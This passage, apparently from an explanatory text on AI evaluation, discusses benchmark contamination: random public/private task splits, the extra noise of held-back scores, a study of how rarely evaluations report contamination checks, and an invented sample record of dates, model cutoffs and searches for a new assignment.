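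This check works only if the two parts are equally difficult, so the makers should divide the tasks at random. Cruz and Aji object that developers can still train for the type of task they see in the public part. The private score is also less precise because it uses fewer tasks. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which models how benchmarks influence developers, gives a formula by which a score based on a held-back quarter of the tasks has twice the noise of one based on the whole set.

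### What a study should report

Readers can judge whether an assignment was new to a model only if the study gives the relevant dates and conditions, which few studies currently do. Angulo and colleagues had two people examine 38 model reports, benchmark papers and outside evaluations. Only 5% fully described what the evaluators had done about direct contamination, and none covered all five types of contamination. The two readers often disagreed about how to classify a document, so the percentages are approximate.

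A study with newly written assignments needs only a few lines for this. Here is an invented record for the castle assignment:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Writing date | Written on 12 October 2026, last changed on 20 October, used for the test on 2 December |
| Publication status | Unpublished; 60 students received it on 2 November; release planned with the paper |
| Model cutoffs | Model A: June 2026, according to its developer. Model B: unknown, released in November 2026 |
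| Search checks | Web and GitHub searches for the function name and three phrases on 20 October and 1 December; no matches |
| Access terms | Model A: developer's servers, no training on prompts, deletion after 30 days. Model B: university computers, no internet access |

Model A's training data ended before the assignment existed, but model B's cutoff is unknown, so model B could in principle have seen a solution if a student posted one in early November. The searches make this less likely but can't rule it out, because a student may have posted the solution under another name or later deleted it.

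Angulo and colleagues allow "unknown" as an answer on their reporting form but ask for the reason: nobody outside the company could know, the researchers could have checked but didn't, or the information is confidential. In the second case, researchers can still check before they publish.
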